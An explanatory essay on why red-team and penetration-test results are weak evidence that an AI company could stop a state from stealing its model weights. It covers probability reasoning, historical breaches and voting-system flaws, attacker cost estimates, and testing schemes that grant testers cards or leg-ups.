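Testers often receive a granted advantage, which is access, knowledge or a simulated exploit that stands in for something a stronger attacker could obtain alone. Suppose the test has a power of 0.9, but the advantages are a little too generous and also let testers into 10% of strong systems. The testers then get into 72 of the 80 weak systems and 2 of the 20 strong ones, so a company whose system is breached has a 2/74 chance, or about 3%, of having a strong one. If the advantages let testers into half of the strong systems, that chance rises to 10/82, or about 12%.

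A break-in with some help still counts against the system, but one with far too much help is weak evidence, since it lowers the chance that the system is strong only from 20% to 12%. A hold would also mean less in these cases, because some strong systems would fall. It would raise the chance to 69% with some help and to 56% with far too much, compared with 71% when strong systems never fall.

These sums also show that a company usually learns more from a break-in than from a hold because testers are usually weaker than the state. If a company could hire testers much stronger than the state, a hold would be excellent evidence of safety and a break-in would mean little.

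### Why is past performance a poor guide?

If a switch works 1,000 times in a row in testing, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. This assumes that future uses will be like the tests. Applying the same method to a network that has survived 1,000 attacks would mean assuming that future attacks will be like the past ones.

But a skilled attacker chooses how to attack, so their attempt can't be treated as a random draw from past attacks. Suppose a program crashes on one input in a billion. Ordinary users will almost never see the crash, but an attacker who knows which input causes it can send that input on the first try. The 1,000 attacks the network survived may also have been nearly identical, sent by criminals who gave up as soon as the attack failed. A state that wants the weights would look for something those criminals did not try.

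Herley and van Oorschot report the usual comparison with bridges. Builders face bad weather, but new kinds of storm don't appear in response to better bridges, whereas attackers adapt to better defences. They don't accept that this puts security beyond the reach of science, because biologists also study organisms that adapt. Herley adds that probabilities remain useful because attackers have limited knowledge and changing methods usually takes some effort or resources. The 20% probability in the calculation above describes the advisers' uncertainty about one system and one attacker, and nobody could find it by counting past attacks.

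A record with no known breaches may also mean only that nobody had enough to gain from attacking, which is why Böhme calls security "a function of incentive". Web browsers show how much difference a skilled person with a reason to attack can make. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, one man, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Chrome alone has about 3.5 billion users, most of whom had presumably browsed for years without noticing anything wrong, and Google has a well-regarded team that searches for flaws.

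### What did thousands of hackers miss in Switzerland?

Swiss Post invited the public to attack its internet voting system from 25 February to 24 March 2019. It offered up to 50,000 Swiss francs for changing votes without detection, and more than 3,000 people registered. Participants submitted 173 findings. Swiss Post accepted 16 of them, all in its least serious category, and nobody broke into the electronic ballot box or changed a vote.

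Swiss Post had also published the source code. While the contest was still running, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced a serious flaw they had found by studying it. The system shuffled the encrypted votes so that nobody could connect them to voters, then produced a mathematical proof that no votes had changed during the shuffle. The researchers showed that whoever controlled a shuffling server could change votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. Researchers soon found more flaws in the code, including one that affected the version some Swiss cantons were already using. Swiss Post suspended the system at the end of March.

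Swiss Post correctly pointed out that an attacker would need control of its servers before exploiting the shuffling flaw, and the contest may well have been fair evidence that the servers were hard to enter from outside. But the proof was there so that voters would not have to trust the people running the servers. Thousands of outsiders trying to get in over the internet were unlikely to test the proof, and adding more of them would not have helped much.

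Access to the code made a similar difference in Australia. *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS 2020/2024* (2024) examines electronic voting software that the territory used in 2020. A strict non-disclosure agreement prevented the researchers from doing a similar analysis that year. When the territory released the 2024 code publicly, they found privacy flaws and a bias in how the system made a random selection, and reported them before the election. The bias was easy to correct, but the privacy problem had no straightforward fix. The lack of reports between 2020 and 2024 was not evidence that the software was free of these problems, because few people could have found them.

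### How did three activists reach a uranium store?

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons, and before 2012 it had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium storage building. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood and hammered at it. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

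The Department of Energy's inspector general found that important security equipment, including a camera that covered the area, had been out of order for months. False alarms were so common that guards had become used to them. The government's oversight of the contractors had failed to catch and correct the early signs of these problems.

Favourable results at the site were already open to doubt. In 2004 the inspector general reported that some guards had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios before a 2003 test, which made the results unreliable. After the 2012 break-in, inspectors found a copy of a forthcoming written security test in a guard's patrol vehicle.

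The activists at Y-12 were nowhere near state level, so the case shows that a test can have low power to detect even weaknesses that amateurs can exploit. Guards who know what is coming may do well on the day of the exercise and still ignore an alarm on an ordinary night. The power of a test depends on whether the defenders behave as they normally would, as well as on how good the attackers are.

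### Why do people trust ciphers that nobody has broken?

Failed attacks can prove little, yet banks and governments rely on ciphers mainly because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. Makers of new encryption products sometimes try to gain similar trust quickly by offering a prize to anyone who can break their product.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier criticised such contests in a 1998 essay, "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests". He argued that they are usually unfair, because the organisers often withhold details that a real attacker could learn. Nobody controls the analysis either, so if the prize goes unclaimed, the public can't tell whether ten experts worked on the problem for months or nobody competent looked at it. The prizes are also usually small compared with what a good analyst could earn for the same hours. Schneier compared a contest to offering money to anyone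 who can burgle his house and take a book from the shelf. If the book is still there, it may be because no capable burglar heard about the offer.

In the calculation above, an unclaimed prize counts as a test that the defence passed, but nobody knows how likely that test was to find a way in if one existed. A contest can still be useful when somebody wins, as Pwn2Own was for the browser makers.

Long public scrutiny is better, but it can fail too. SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was based on a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, and its designers entered it in NIST's public competition for such methods in 2017. Specialists studied it for years, and in July 2022 NIST advanced it to a further round of study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a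 key for the smallest recommended version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer.

Their attack used a theorem from 1997, so the main mathematical tool had been available the whole time. Jao said afterwards that cryptographers, including himself, often don't know as much of the relevant mathematics as they should. Many people had examined SIKE, but they seem to have missed the same thing because they had mostly learned to look for the same kinds of weakness. Their ten years of work was therefore weaker evidence that SIKE was secure than it seemed.

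An old cipher still deserves less doubt than a privately tested company network. Researchers who attack a well-known cipher have its full design and unlimited time, and breaking it can make their careers. They come from many countries and several branches of mathematics, so their blind spots probably overlap less than those of five firms that hire from the same pool. They also publish partial successes, such as an attack on a weakened version, so others can see how close anyone has come and build on the work. A private red team usually delivers a confidential report, so the next team may start with almost nothing.

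Böhme cites an older argument by the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process, in which more and more people examine it. Ciphers go through something similar. SIKE had been through less of it than the older methods that most of the internet relies on, and the attack became public quickly because its discoverers had every reason to announce it. (An intelligence service that had found the same attack earlier would have kept quiet, which is one limit of public scrutiny that no amount of time removes.)

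A cipher also stays the same while people study it, so evidence from failed attacks can build up over decades. The AI company's network changes every time an engineer sets up a server or a new employee gets a password, so some of what the red team tested may no longer exist by the time it finishes its report.

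## How much would it cost to imitate a state?

When a company's defences hold in a penetration test, the result would be stronger evidence if the testers were as capable as a foreign intelligence service. But imitating the most capable attackers would cost up to $1 billion per attempt, and several of the things a state uses are unavailable to a testing firm at any price.

### Five testers against a thousand

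Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard with RAND's OC5 attackers in mind, a class that covers operations with up to 1,000 people working for years. The number is a measure of capability, so a real operation might use fewer people with better tools.

Commercial red teams are much smaller. European Union rules require large financial firms to undergo threat-led tests. The minimum is a manager and two other testers, actively attacking for twelve weeks, so five testers for twelve weeks is a fairly generous estimate for a serious commercial test. That is 5 × 12/52, or about 1.2 person-years. If "years" means two years, 1,000 people supply 2,000 person-years, about 1,700 times as much.

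| Team or attacker | People | Time | Person-years | Compared with the twelve-week test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Pentagon red team in a short exercise | 15 | 2 weeks | 0.6 | half |
| Commercial red team | 5 (assumed) | 12 weeks | 1.2 | 1 |
| OC3 | 10 | 6 months (assumed) | 5 | 4 times |
| OC4 | 100 | 1 year | 100 | 87 times |
| OC5 | 1,000 | 2 years (assumed) | 2,000 | 1,700 times |

The commercial team is below the ceiling for OC3, the class for crime syndicates. At an assumed $2,000 per tester per day, its 300 working days would cost $600,000, which is also within OC3's $1 million limit.

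That works out at about $520,000 per person-year, close to the $500,000 that an OC5 attacker has if it spends $1 billion on 2,000 person-years. So RAND's top budget is roughly what it would cost to hire that many people at a consultant's rates. A company would still lack the state's existing infrastructure and access unless it paid for them separately.

A state with 1,700 times the labour isn't 1,700 times as likely to get in, because extra people soon start repeating each other's work, and many of them would probably be running servers or reading stolen documents. But some routes require a minimum amount of labour. If it takes fifty people a year to design a doctored chip, five people with twelve weeks have to leave that route out, because a partial design would be of no use to them.

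These figures are also less precise than they look. RAND based its work largely on interviews with 32 experts, including six national-security staff and 14 people from frontier AI companies. Its scores for which attackers could carry out which attacks are rough averages of expert opinion. The ratio of 1,700 could easily be several times too high or too low. Even if it were only 170, the gap would be far too large for a company to close by extending the contract.

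### Why does the price rise so steeply?

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, sorts attackers into six tiers by what they can do about flaws.

| Tiers | What the attackers can do | The board's example |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | exploit flaws that are already public | emails with malicious attachments |
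| III and IV | discover new flaws and exploit them | Flame, complex spying software that probably took a well-funded team to write |
| V and VI | create flaws in products that were otherwise well protected | typewriters that Soviet engineers had secretly altered |

Attackers at the bottom mostly copy other people's methods. When the board wrote, anyone could buy a ready-made attack kit for $40 to $4,000, because someone else had already done the research. Attackers in the middle tiers have to employ researchers, who may search for months and find nothing useful. Those at the top put billions of dollars and years of work into creating flaws, for example by influencing how a company designs a product or by tampering with it on its way to the buyer.

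Tier VI attackers can also combine hacking with spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, and they have the people and money to run many such operations at once. The board accepts that, given enough time, they could arguably get into almost any target this way. It adds that these operations are expensive, so even a leading power has to choose its targets.

According to the board, states start with the simplest methods that will work, partly to hide among ordinary criminals and partly to avoid exposing their best techniques. So a state's attack on a weak target is cheap to imitate. Pentagon red teams "invariably" got into military networks with Tier I and II methods, and a state attacking the same networks would probably have used much the same ones.

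The expensive methods matter when the cheap ones have failed, as when a company's red team has just reported that the defences held. To learn more, the company has to pay for a higher tier of test, so the cost of a useful test rises with the quality of the defence. Similarly, the 2017 *Cybersecurity* chapter from the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports that military networks had become harder to enter and concludes that the red teams would also have to get better at portraying advanced attackers.

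### A stock of zero-days

A state can begin an operation with zero-days it already holds, while a testing firm usually begins with none for the products its client uses. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined about 200 exploits that a private group had accumulated over 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average between the flaw's discovery and its public disclosure. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

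Because exploits often last for years, a buyer can build up a large collection over time. A service that acquires ten exploits a year, each lasting 6.9 years on average, will eventually hold about 69 at once, compared with one for a red team that finds a single exploit during its contract.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a higher figure the same year. They studied more than 4,300 reported flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and found that 15% to 20% had more than one independent discoverer within a year. Flaws that bug hunters report are probably easier to find than flaws that a specialist group has kept secret, so the lower figure seems a better guide to a state's stock. On either figure, a short test would be unlikely to find the flaw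 a state had in reserve.

Once the group had a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, which would fit into a twelve-week test. The search for a flaw is harder to plan, since nobody can promise a client that one will turn up by a certain date.

The testers could try to buy an exploit instead. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered researchers $5 million to $7 million for a set of exploits that would take over an iPhone, and up to $3 million for one against the Chrome browser. These are maximum payments, and customers presumably pay the broker more. A single purchase would cost several times as much as the $600,000 test. These brokers also tend to sell only to governments, and using an exploit in a test risks revealing it to defenders who would report it to the software's maker.

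States and other well-funded attackers regularly use zero-days. Google counted 75 exploited zero-days in 2024, down from 98 in 2023, and 44% of the 2024 flaws were in products made for businesses. Attackers often targeted security and networking equipment. The count leaves out undetected attacks. All these figures also come from before AI systems became good at finding flaws, and those systems may be shortening the time that stockpiled zero-days stay usable.

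### What else can't a testing firm buy?

Soviet bugging of American typewriters shows how far a state may go. Between 1976 and 1984, the Soviets got sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters with an altered part into the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The part looked exactly like the metal bar it replaced, but sent nearly every keystroke to a nearby Soviet listening post. The Americans found out only because another country's intelligence service warned them. According to the Defense Science Board, about 25 NSA engineers then worked six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the device, and at first they argued about whether IBM had installed the odd circuits itself.

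A red team hired to test the embassy could have picked locks and tricked the staff, but it couldn't have invented a new kind of integrated circuit and built it into office equipment. The board thinks a modern version of this attack is very feasible. An attacker could replace the chip inside a processor's package with one that works normally until it receives a certain input, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal it. AI companies buy processors in enormous numbers, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks.

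Testers can also imitate only some of the ways a state might attack through a company's staff. They can send an engineer a fake email, but they can't threaten the engineer's parents, and a client is unlikely to let them offer a real bribe. The draft standard proposes five levels of staff vetting and monitoring as the closest a private company can get to government clearances, and leaves open whether this would be enough without a government's help. A red team can't test that, because it can't put staff under the kind of pressure the vetting is meant to withstand.

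The same is true of intercepted communications. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to protect the links between their sites with two encryption devices from different suppliers. They don't know whether even several approved devices in a row would stop a state from reading traffic on a long-distance connection. A firm would need lawful access to the cables and something like a national agency's code-breakers to test this.

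Testers sometimes enter buildings, but they remain subject to the law. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test several courthouses. Two of its staff set off an alarm at one, waited for the police and showed their authorisation. The county sheriff arrested them anyway, and they spent the night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. A state's own officers also run a risk when they break into a building abroad, but their government can decide that the risk is acceptable and will usually protect them if they get home.

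A firm also can't copy methods it doesn't know. RAND included a few advanced attacks in its list because several experts said states had carried them out, although there was no public evidence of this. Testers without the right clearances would learn from the list that such attacks are possible, but not necessarily how to perform them.

Imitating a state also takes time. An intelligence service can help a student get the right degree and wait five years for them to join the company, while a commercial team has to show its client results by the end of the quarter.

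### Even the Pentagon lacks the testers

The US military has more money than any AI company, a legal right to attack its own networks, and the NSA to certify its red teams. It still struggles to imitate state attackers, according to years of reports from its test office.

Red teams usually had less time than a real adversary would. In its 2017 chapter, DOT&E says that most test and training events lasted one to two weeks, and that a five-day exercise was barely long enough for troops to confirm they could do their basic, non-cyber jobs. Commands therefore usually trained with little interference from hackers, which DOT&E thought might give them false confidence. Some red teams had longer to plan and attack, and they often found more flaws. A few also had standing permission to work on a network over a long period, called persistent cyber operations, and found weaknesses that would otherwise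 have gone unnoticed.

There were also too few testers. In 2017 the red teams couldn't meet demand, which caused clashes and delays. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for 2021 describes them as "stretched thin". The following year DOT&E reported that persistent shortages of staff and resources limited assessments against teams imitating nation-states. In its account of 2023, it asked for more testers because commands now wanted more realistic exercises.

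DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), suggests that the difficulty continues. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Those verdicts cover every kind of testing, including tests of missiles and radios, but the limits on testing that the office lists include networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. Of the 12 systems it assessed for survivability, it judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The shortfalls were mostly due to cyber vulnerabilities. The report also lists cyber among the gaps in test capability that the department must close.

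The office that checks these tests had large staff cuts in 2025. GAO found that the cuts left the remaining employees with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the office staffed its new cyber and space units faster than most others. The cuts make it harder to notice when a test was too easy, though they don't directly reduce the number of red-team members, who mainly belong to the armed services.

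More money might not solve the problem quickly. Schab (2017), in *Tackling DoD Cyber Red Team Deficiencies Through Systems Engineering*, argues that the Pentagon had never properly defined what its red teams should be able to do. He wrote the paper for a professional certification and relied partly on his own observations and interviews, so it is weaker evidence than the official reports, but it describes the shortage first-hand. Teams had 8 to 15 members. Most were military staff, who moved to another post at about the time they became competent, and civilians often left for better pay. Members got at most a week or two of training a year and relied heavily on commercial tools.

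The certification process mainly checked that a team would not damage the networks it attacked. According to Schab, nobody checked whether the team could convincingly imitate a particular state. Some teams were noticeably better at this than others, so if defences held against two certified teams, one test might have been much more likely than the other to expose a weakness.

Schab also reports that some commanders admitted, off the record, to restricting red teams for fear of looking bad. An executive whose bonus depends on a good security report might be tempted to do the same. Even a billion-dollar team would not help much if the client's rules kept it away from the weak spots.

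### Could a company pay for direct proof?

People who want AI companies to have "state-proof" security sometimes define it as an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority effort by a leading cyber power would fail to steal the model weights within two years. In principle, a company could test whether it meets this standard by running full-scale simulated campaigns and counting how many reached the weights.

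If a campaign has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent campaigns all fail is 0.8^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 20%, the company needs this chance to be below 5%. That takes 14 campaigns, all of which fail, since 0.8^13 is 5.5% and 0.8^14 is 4.4%. To claim that the success rate is at most 10%, it needs 29. If one campaign succeeds, the company has to run more to support the same claim.

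| Claim | Campaigns if none gets in | Campaigns if exactly one gets in | Cost at $1 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 20% succeed | 14 | 22 | $14 billion or $22 billion |
| at most 10% succeed | 29 | 46 | $29 billion or $46 billion |

If the company spent up to $1 billion on a single campaign and the attackers didn't break in, it could say with 95% confidence only that such campaigns succeed less than 95% of the time.

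A good system could also easily fail the programme. If each campaign has a 10% chance of breaking in, the chance that all 14 fail is 0.9^14, or about 23%. A company that meets the stricter standard should therefore expect at least one break-in during a programme meant to prove the looser one. It would then have to decide whether to continue the programme with the flaw in place or repair it, and after a repair the later campaigns would be attacking a different system.

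The calculation assumes that the 14 campaigns are independent, which is doubtful. Very few people have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, so the teams would probably share members, or at least teachers, and therefore blind spots. Running the two-year campaigns one after another would take 28 years, and the company would have replaced most of its network by then. If they ran at the same time, alarms set off by one team would make the others more likely to be caught.

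A company could manage with fewer campaigns if it was willing to rely on what it already believed. Suppose its advisers think a campaign's chance of success is either 10% or 60%, and consider the two equally likely. Four failed campaigns would make them 96% sure that the lower figure was right, because four failures are about 26 times as likely at 10% as at 60% (0.9^4 compared with 0.4^4). This would still cost $4 billion, and the 96% figure depends on the advisers being right to rule out every chance between 10% and 60%.

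Critics of the 80% to 90% standard doubt that anyone can meet it. They argue that no known measures would protect a file in daily use that well for two years against such an effort. They expect companies to find the necessary isolation intolerable, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. If these critics are right, the simulations would end quickly. If each campaign had an even chance of success, the first break-in would come on average at the second attempt. Disproving a claim to meet the standard would then cost around $2 billion, compared with at least $14 billion to support it.

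A very rich company or a government that cared enough might be able to spend even $14 billion. But imitating a state would also take 28,000 person-years of work from the kind of people testing firms can't hire, and most such people already work for the intelligence services.

### What would a normal test have missed?

FireEye was one of the best-known security companies in the United States, and its red teams imitated advanced attackers for its customers. In December 2020 it announced that intruders had stolen the tools those teams used. The company had become suspicious when someone registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account, and its investigation led to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations used to manage their networks.

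The attackers had got into SolarWinds by September 2019. They tampered with the process that builds Orion from its source code, so that SolarWinds signed and distributed their malicious code in updates from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The code lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, who then chose far fewer victims, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. DOT&E noted that the attackers used novel techniques and erased signs of their presence, which gave them months of access.

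Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2021 that the company's analysts thought more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the attack. Outsiders can't check that estimate, and Microsoft, as a victim, had some reason to stress how strong the attackers were. It is better established that the intruders spent about fifteen months on the operation, which began at another company.

A normal red team at FireEye would not have followed that route. Contracts rarely let testers attack the client's suppliers, and no responsible client would let them put hostile code into a product that thousands of other organisations would install. The testers would have seen an Orion server running the latest official update and would probably have counted that in the defenders' favour. In its 2025 report, DOT&E recommends that the military assess the security of the places where its software is built and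 of the relevant supply chains, which would cover some of what such tests leave out.

The attack on MITRE was less elaborate. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and maintains ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that red teams worldwide use to plan their work. In April 2024 it disclosed that a foreign state's hackers had entered NERVE, an unclassified network its staff used for research and prototyping. The hackers exploited two flaws in the Ivanti VPN that let people connect to the network from outside. They started around the end of December 2023, before Ivanti announced the flaws on 10 January 2024.

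The attackers took over existing login sessions, which got them past the extra check MITRE required at login. They then used a compromised administrator's account to reach the machines that ran the network's virtual servers, and installed software that would let them return. MITRE followed the official advice to update and harden the VPN, but didn't notice at the time that the intruders had moved deeper into the network. MITRE reported no sign that they had reached its main corporate network or its partners' systems.

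A red team that tested NERVE in the autumn of 2023 would probably have looked for known flaws in the VPN, found none that worked and tried something else. If that had failed too, it would have reported that the defences held. Yet after getting through the VPN, the real attackers mostly used ordinary methods that a competent team could have copied. The red team would mainly have lacked the two Ivanti exploits, and MITRE could have made up for that at almost no cost by giving it a login behind the VPN.

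## Can testers be given the advantages they lack?

MITRE could have given its testers a login behind the VPN. Some of the other advantages that testers can be given stand in for things that would cost a state millions of dollars.

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report on model weights. Since no testing team could plausibly match the resources of the strongest attackers, Nevo would give testers privileges instead. They might start with passwords that a capable attacker could probably get. The company might explain how its security works, so that they don't spend months finding out. They might also hold a few cards that each count as a zero-day. When a system is too hard to break, a tester can play a card and the company lets them through.

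The passwords can replace a bribe that no client would allow, and the explanation can replace months of study. The cards save the most money, because three Chrome exploits at the top price Crowdfense offered would cost $9 million, fifteen times as much as the $600,000 test.

A card can also stand in for an attack through a supplier. FireEye's testers couldn't have spent fifteen months tampering with Orion, but they could have used a card to gain access to the Orion server and continued the test from there.

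### How do European banks help their testers?

European banking supervisors have written rules for this kind of help. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) classes as significant must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. The ECB has adopted its TIBER-EU framework for these tests.

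The technical standard for them, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), defines a "leg-up" as "the assistance or information provided by the control team to the testers" so that they can continue along an attack path. The control team is the small group of bank staff who manage the test in secret. Testers qualify for a leg-up if they can't get further by themselves and there is "no other reasonable alternative". A shortage of time or resources is an acceptable reason.

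The testers plan most leg-ups in advance. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), they set out what each one consists of, who will grant it and by what date. If they miss a milestone, they can take the leg-up and move on to the next stage, so they don't spend most of a twelve-week test trying to get in. The control team has to prepare the access early enough to hand it over without delay and without alerting the defenders.

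The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) also limits the help the bank may give testers. A leg-up shouldn't give them their target or switch off a security control. Background information that the bank provides for planning should be something "an advanced attacker with more time" and no regard for law or ethics could have obtained.

A leg-up can be harder to interpret than a card. The ECB allows one when the testers run out of time or when the bank "has been successful in protecting itself". In the second case, a later break-in doesn't cancel the bank's earlier success. If a bank's login system stops the testers for five weeks, and they break in after the control team gives them an account, the bank has learned that its login system is fairly good but the systems behind it are not. A summary that reports only the break-in would omit the finding about the login system.

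The rules do require a fuller record. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires testers to report every leg-up. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), the bank's own summary covers the leg-ups used, which targets the testers did and didn't reach, and any times the defenders detected the testers.

Outsiders see much less. The Commission forbids testers to disclose results without authorisation. The Bank of England has published summaries of its CBEST findings, which describe recurring weaknesses such as poor passwords, excessive access rights and unpatched systems, without naming the banks. The summaries help banks decide what to fix, but readers can't use them to calculate how often testers get in, or how often they would have got in without help.

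Supervisors could probably answer that question from the summaries they already receive. If they published the share of targets that testers reached with and without leg-ups, other industries could judge much better how much the help matters. Without those figures, the case for leg-ups rests on reasoning and on the experience of the people who run the tests.

### White cards and assumed breaches

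US military exercises have referees, known as the white cell, who can give the players a white card. The card describes something that everyone must treat as having happened, for example that the attackers now have an administrator's password.

The military also gives its testers knowledge. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) split the testing of a new system into two phases. In the first, testers worked openly with the programme's staff, read documents, inspected the equipment and ran scans. DOT&E wanted this phase "to substitute for reconnaissance activities" where necessary, so that the team playing the adversary in the second phase could skip some of its research.

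Commercial firms sell "assumed breach" tests, in which the team starts with a foothold inside the network, typically an ordinary employee's laptop and account. The client accepts that someone will eventually click on a bad link and wants to know what an attacker could do afterwards. This is often a sensible use of twelve weeks, but it can't show how hard it would have been to gain the foothold.

Another kind of help is easier to overlook. When the defenders catch the testers, the Commission's rules allow, as a last resort, "catch-and-release", in which the testers resume the attack. If they then reach the target, the result depends on the assumption that a real intruder would have been able to continue after being caught. The report should treat the release as an advantage, just as it would a password given to the testers.

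### An advantage becomes an assumption

If the defences hold in a test without cards, the company might claim that "five testers could not copy the weights file in twelve weeks". If the testers are given one card, for a VPN exploit, the claim becomes "five testers with an exploit for our VPN could not copy the weights file in twelve weeks". The testers don't have to find the exploit, because the company assumes the attacker already has one.

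The result applies only if the assumption about the attacker's resources is true. If the real attacker has two exploits, a test in which the defences held against one doesn't show that they would hold against both. The test can't show whether the assumption is true, so the company needs other evidence, such as the record of past attacks on similar products.

People who dislike the result tend to dispute the assumption only after the test, as some of the weapons officials in GAO's review did. Under Nevo's rule, if testers with privileges get in, the defenders can't then say, "But an actor without the privileges wouldn't succeed", because the testers received the privileges only on the grounds that a more capable attacker would have the equivalent.

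The rule seems right as long as the company agreed to the privileges before the test. If its security chief thinks that no state has an exploit for the VPN, the chief should say so while the contract is being discussed, so that the company can use fewer cards or use them elsewhere. After the test, the chief can still say that an ordinary criminal gang might not have got in, which may well be true but doesn't show whether a state could.

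### A test with no card, one card and three cards

Suppose the company with the weights file is worried about an OC4 operation and hires five testers for 24 weeks. To avoid putting the real weights at risk, the company stores a dummy file of the same size next to them, and the testers try to copy it to a machine outside the company. Anyone outside must get past four barriers: the VPN, the system that checks logins, the server that manages the machines running the model, and the storage server.

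The team has no card for the first 12 weeks. If it hasn't reached the file by then, it gets one card for the next six weeks and two more for the last six. The company writes down what a card does:

- The testers can play it only on a machine they can already connect to, because a real exploit would also need a connection.
- It gives them control of that machine and nothing beyond it.
- All alarms stay on, and the defenders may throw the team out.

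*Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a course from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, advises that a hypothesis tested with a red team should be one that the test can confirm or reject. So the company also writes down, before the test starts, what it will conclude from each result.

| Stage | If the testers get in | If the defences hold |
|---|---|---|
| No card, weeks 1 to 12 | Professional criminals could probably do the same, and so could a state | The defences withstood this team's ordinary methods, which is weak evidence about a state |
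| One card, weeks 13 to 18 | One zero-day and ordinary skill are enough, so the company depends too much on a single barrier | This team could not get from one zero-day to the file in the time it had |
| Three cards, weeks 19 to 24 | An attacker willing to use three zero-days could probably get in, though a gang without them might not | Three zero-days were not enough for this team, which is fairly good evidence about attackers who rely on software flaws |

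Suppose the team makes no progress in the first 12 weeks. It then uses its first card on the VPN and spends six weeks exploring the office network, but can't get an administrator's login. Finally, it uses the other two cards on the login system and the management server, finds a storage password in a configuration file, and copies the dummy file out over a weekend. The company should report all three stages, because a customer who fears criminals can take some comfort from the first, while one who fears a determined state should look at the last.

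A team with three cards can do everything it could do with none, so defences that hold against three cards would also hold in the easier stages, provided the team had enough time. A confident company could therefore start with three cards and save several months. But if the testers got in, it wouldn't know whether one card, or none, would have been enough. A company that expects to do badly should start without cards. If the testers get in by the second week, it can stop the test, fix what they found and keep the rest of the budget for another attempt.

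By week 19 the testers have studied the network for more than four months, and some of their success in the later stages will be due to that rather than to the cards. A state would probably take at least as long, so this makes the test more realistic.

### What happens with too many cards?

Two hypothetical companies have the same four barriers. The testers' chance of getting past each barrier unaided in the time available is 50% at the careless company and 10% at the careful one. Each card removes one barrier, and the testers have to get past all the others.

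| Cards | Chance of a break-in at the careless company | Chance of a break-in at the careful company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Without cards, the careless company's defences hold 94% of the time and the careful company's almost always, so a hold barely helps to tell the two apart. With three cards, the careless company's defences hold only half the time and the careful company's 90% of the time, so a hold is stronger evidence that a company is careful.

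A break-in is weaker evidence of carelessness the more cards the testers have. With one card, a break-in is 125 times as likely at the careless company as at the careful one. With three, it is only five times as likely. With four, the testers have an exploit for each of the four barriers and always get into both companies, so the test can't distinguish between them.

The percentages are invented, and real barriers are rarely this independent. One administrator's password might open three of them, so the careless company would be broken into much more often than the table shows. Four cards also wouldn't guarantee a break-in if the defenders noticed the team and removed it. A company that only wants to test its alarms might reasonably hand out as many cards as the team can use, as long as it doesn't present the result as a test of its barriers.

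Testers will normally play a card on whatever is hardest for them. If a company has spent most of its budget on one superb barrier, the first card will therefore remove it, and the company will find out how good its other defences are. This is probably the most useful thing a single card can do for an organisation worried about zero-days.

### How many cards are fair?

A state may have dozens of exploits in stock, but each use of an exploit risks revealing it, so the number of cards testers get should depend on how many exploits the state would be willing to risk on this target. MITRE's attackers used two. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, used four zero-days in Windows in an operation of the highest priority. Based on these examples, one to four cards seems defensible, but two cases are a small sample, and undetected attacks might have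 used more or fewer.

Nevo gives other reasons to be generous with cards. China requires researchers and companies with a presence there to report the flaws they find to its government, which he says passes them to its offensive hackers. A capable state can also get a steady supply of new flaws by breaking into the channels other people use to report them. As of 2024, he thought that the software used to train AI models was even less secure than most other software, and that the built-in code on AI chips usually went unaudited. It would therefore be reasonable to give an AI company's testers a card for that code.

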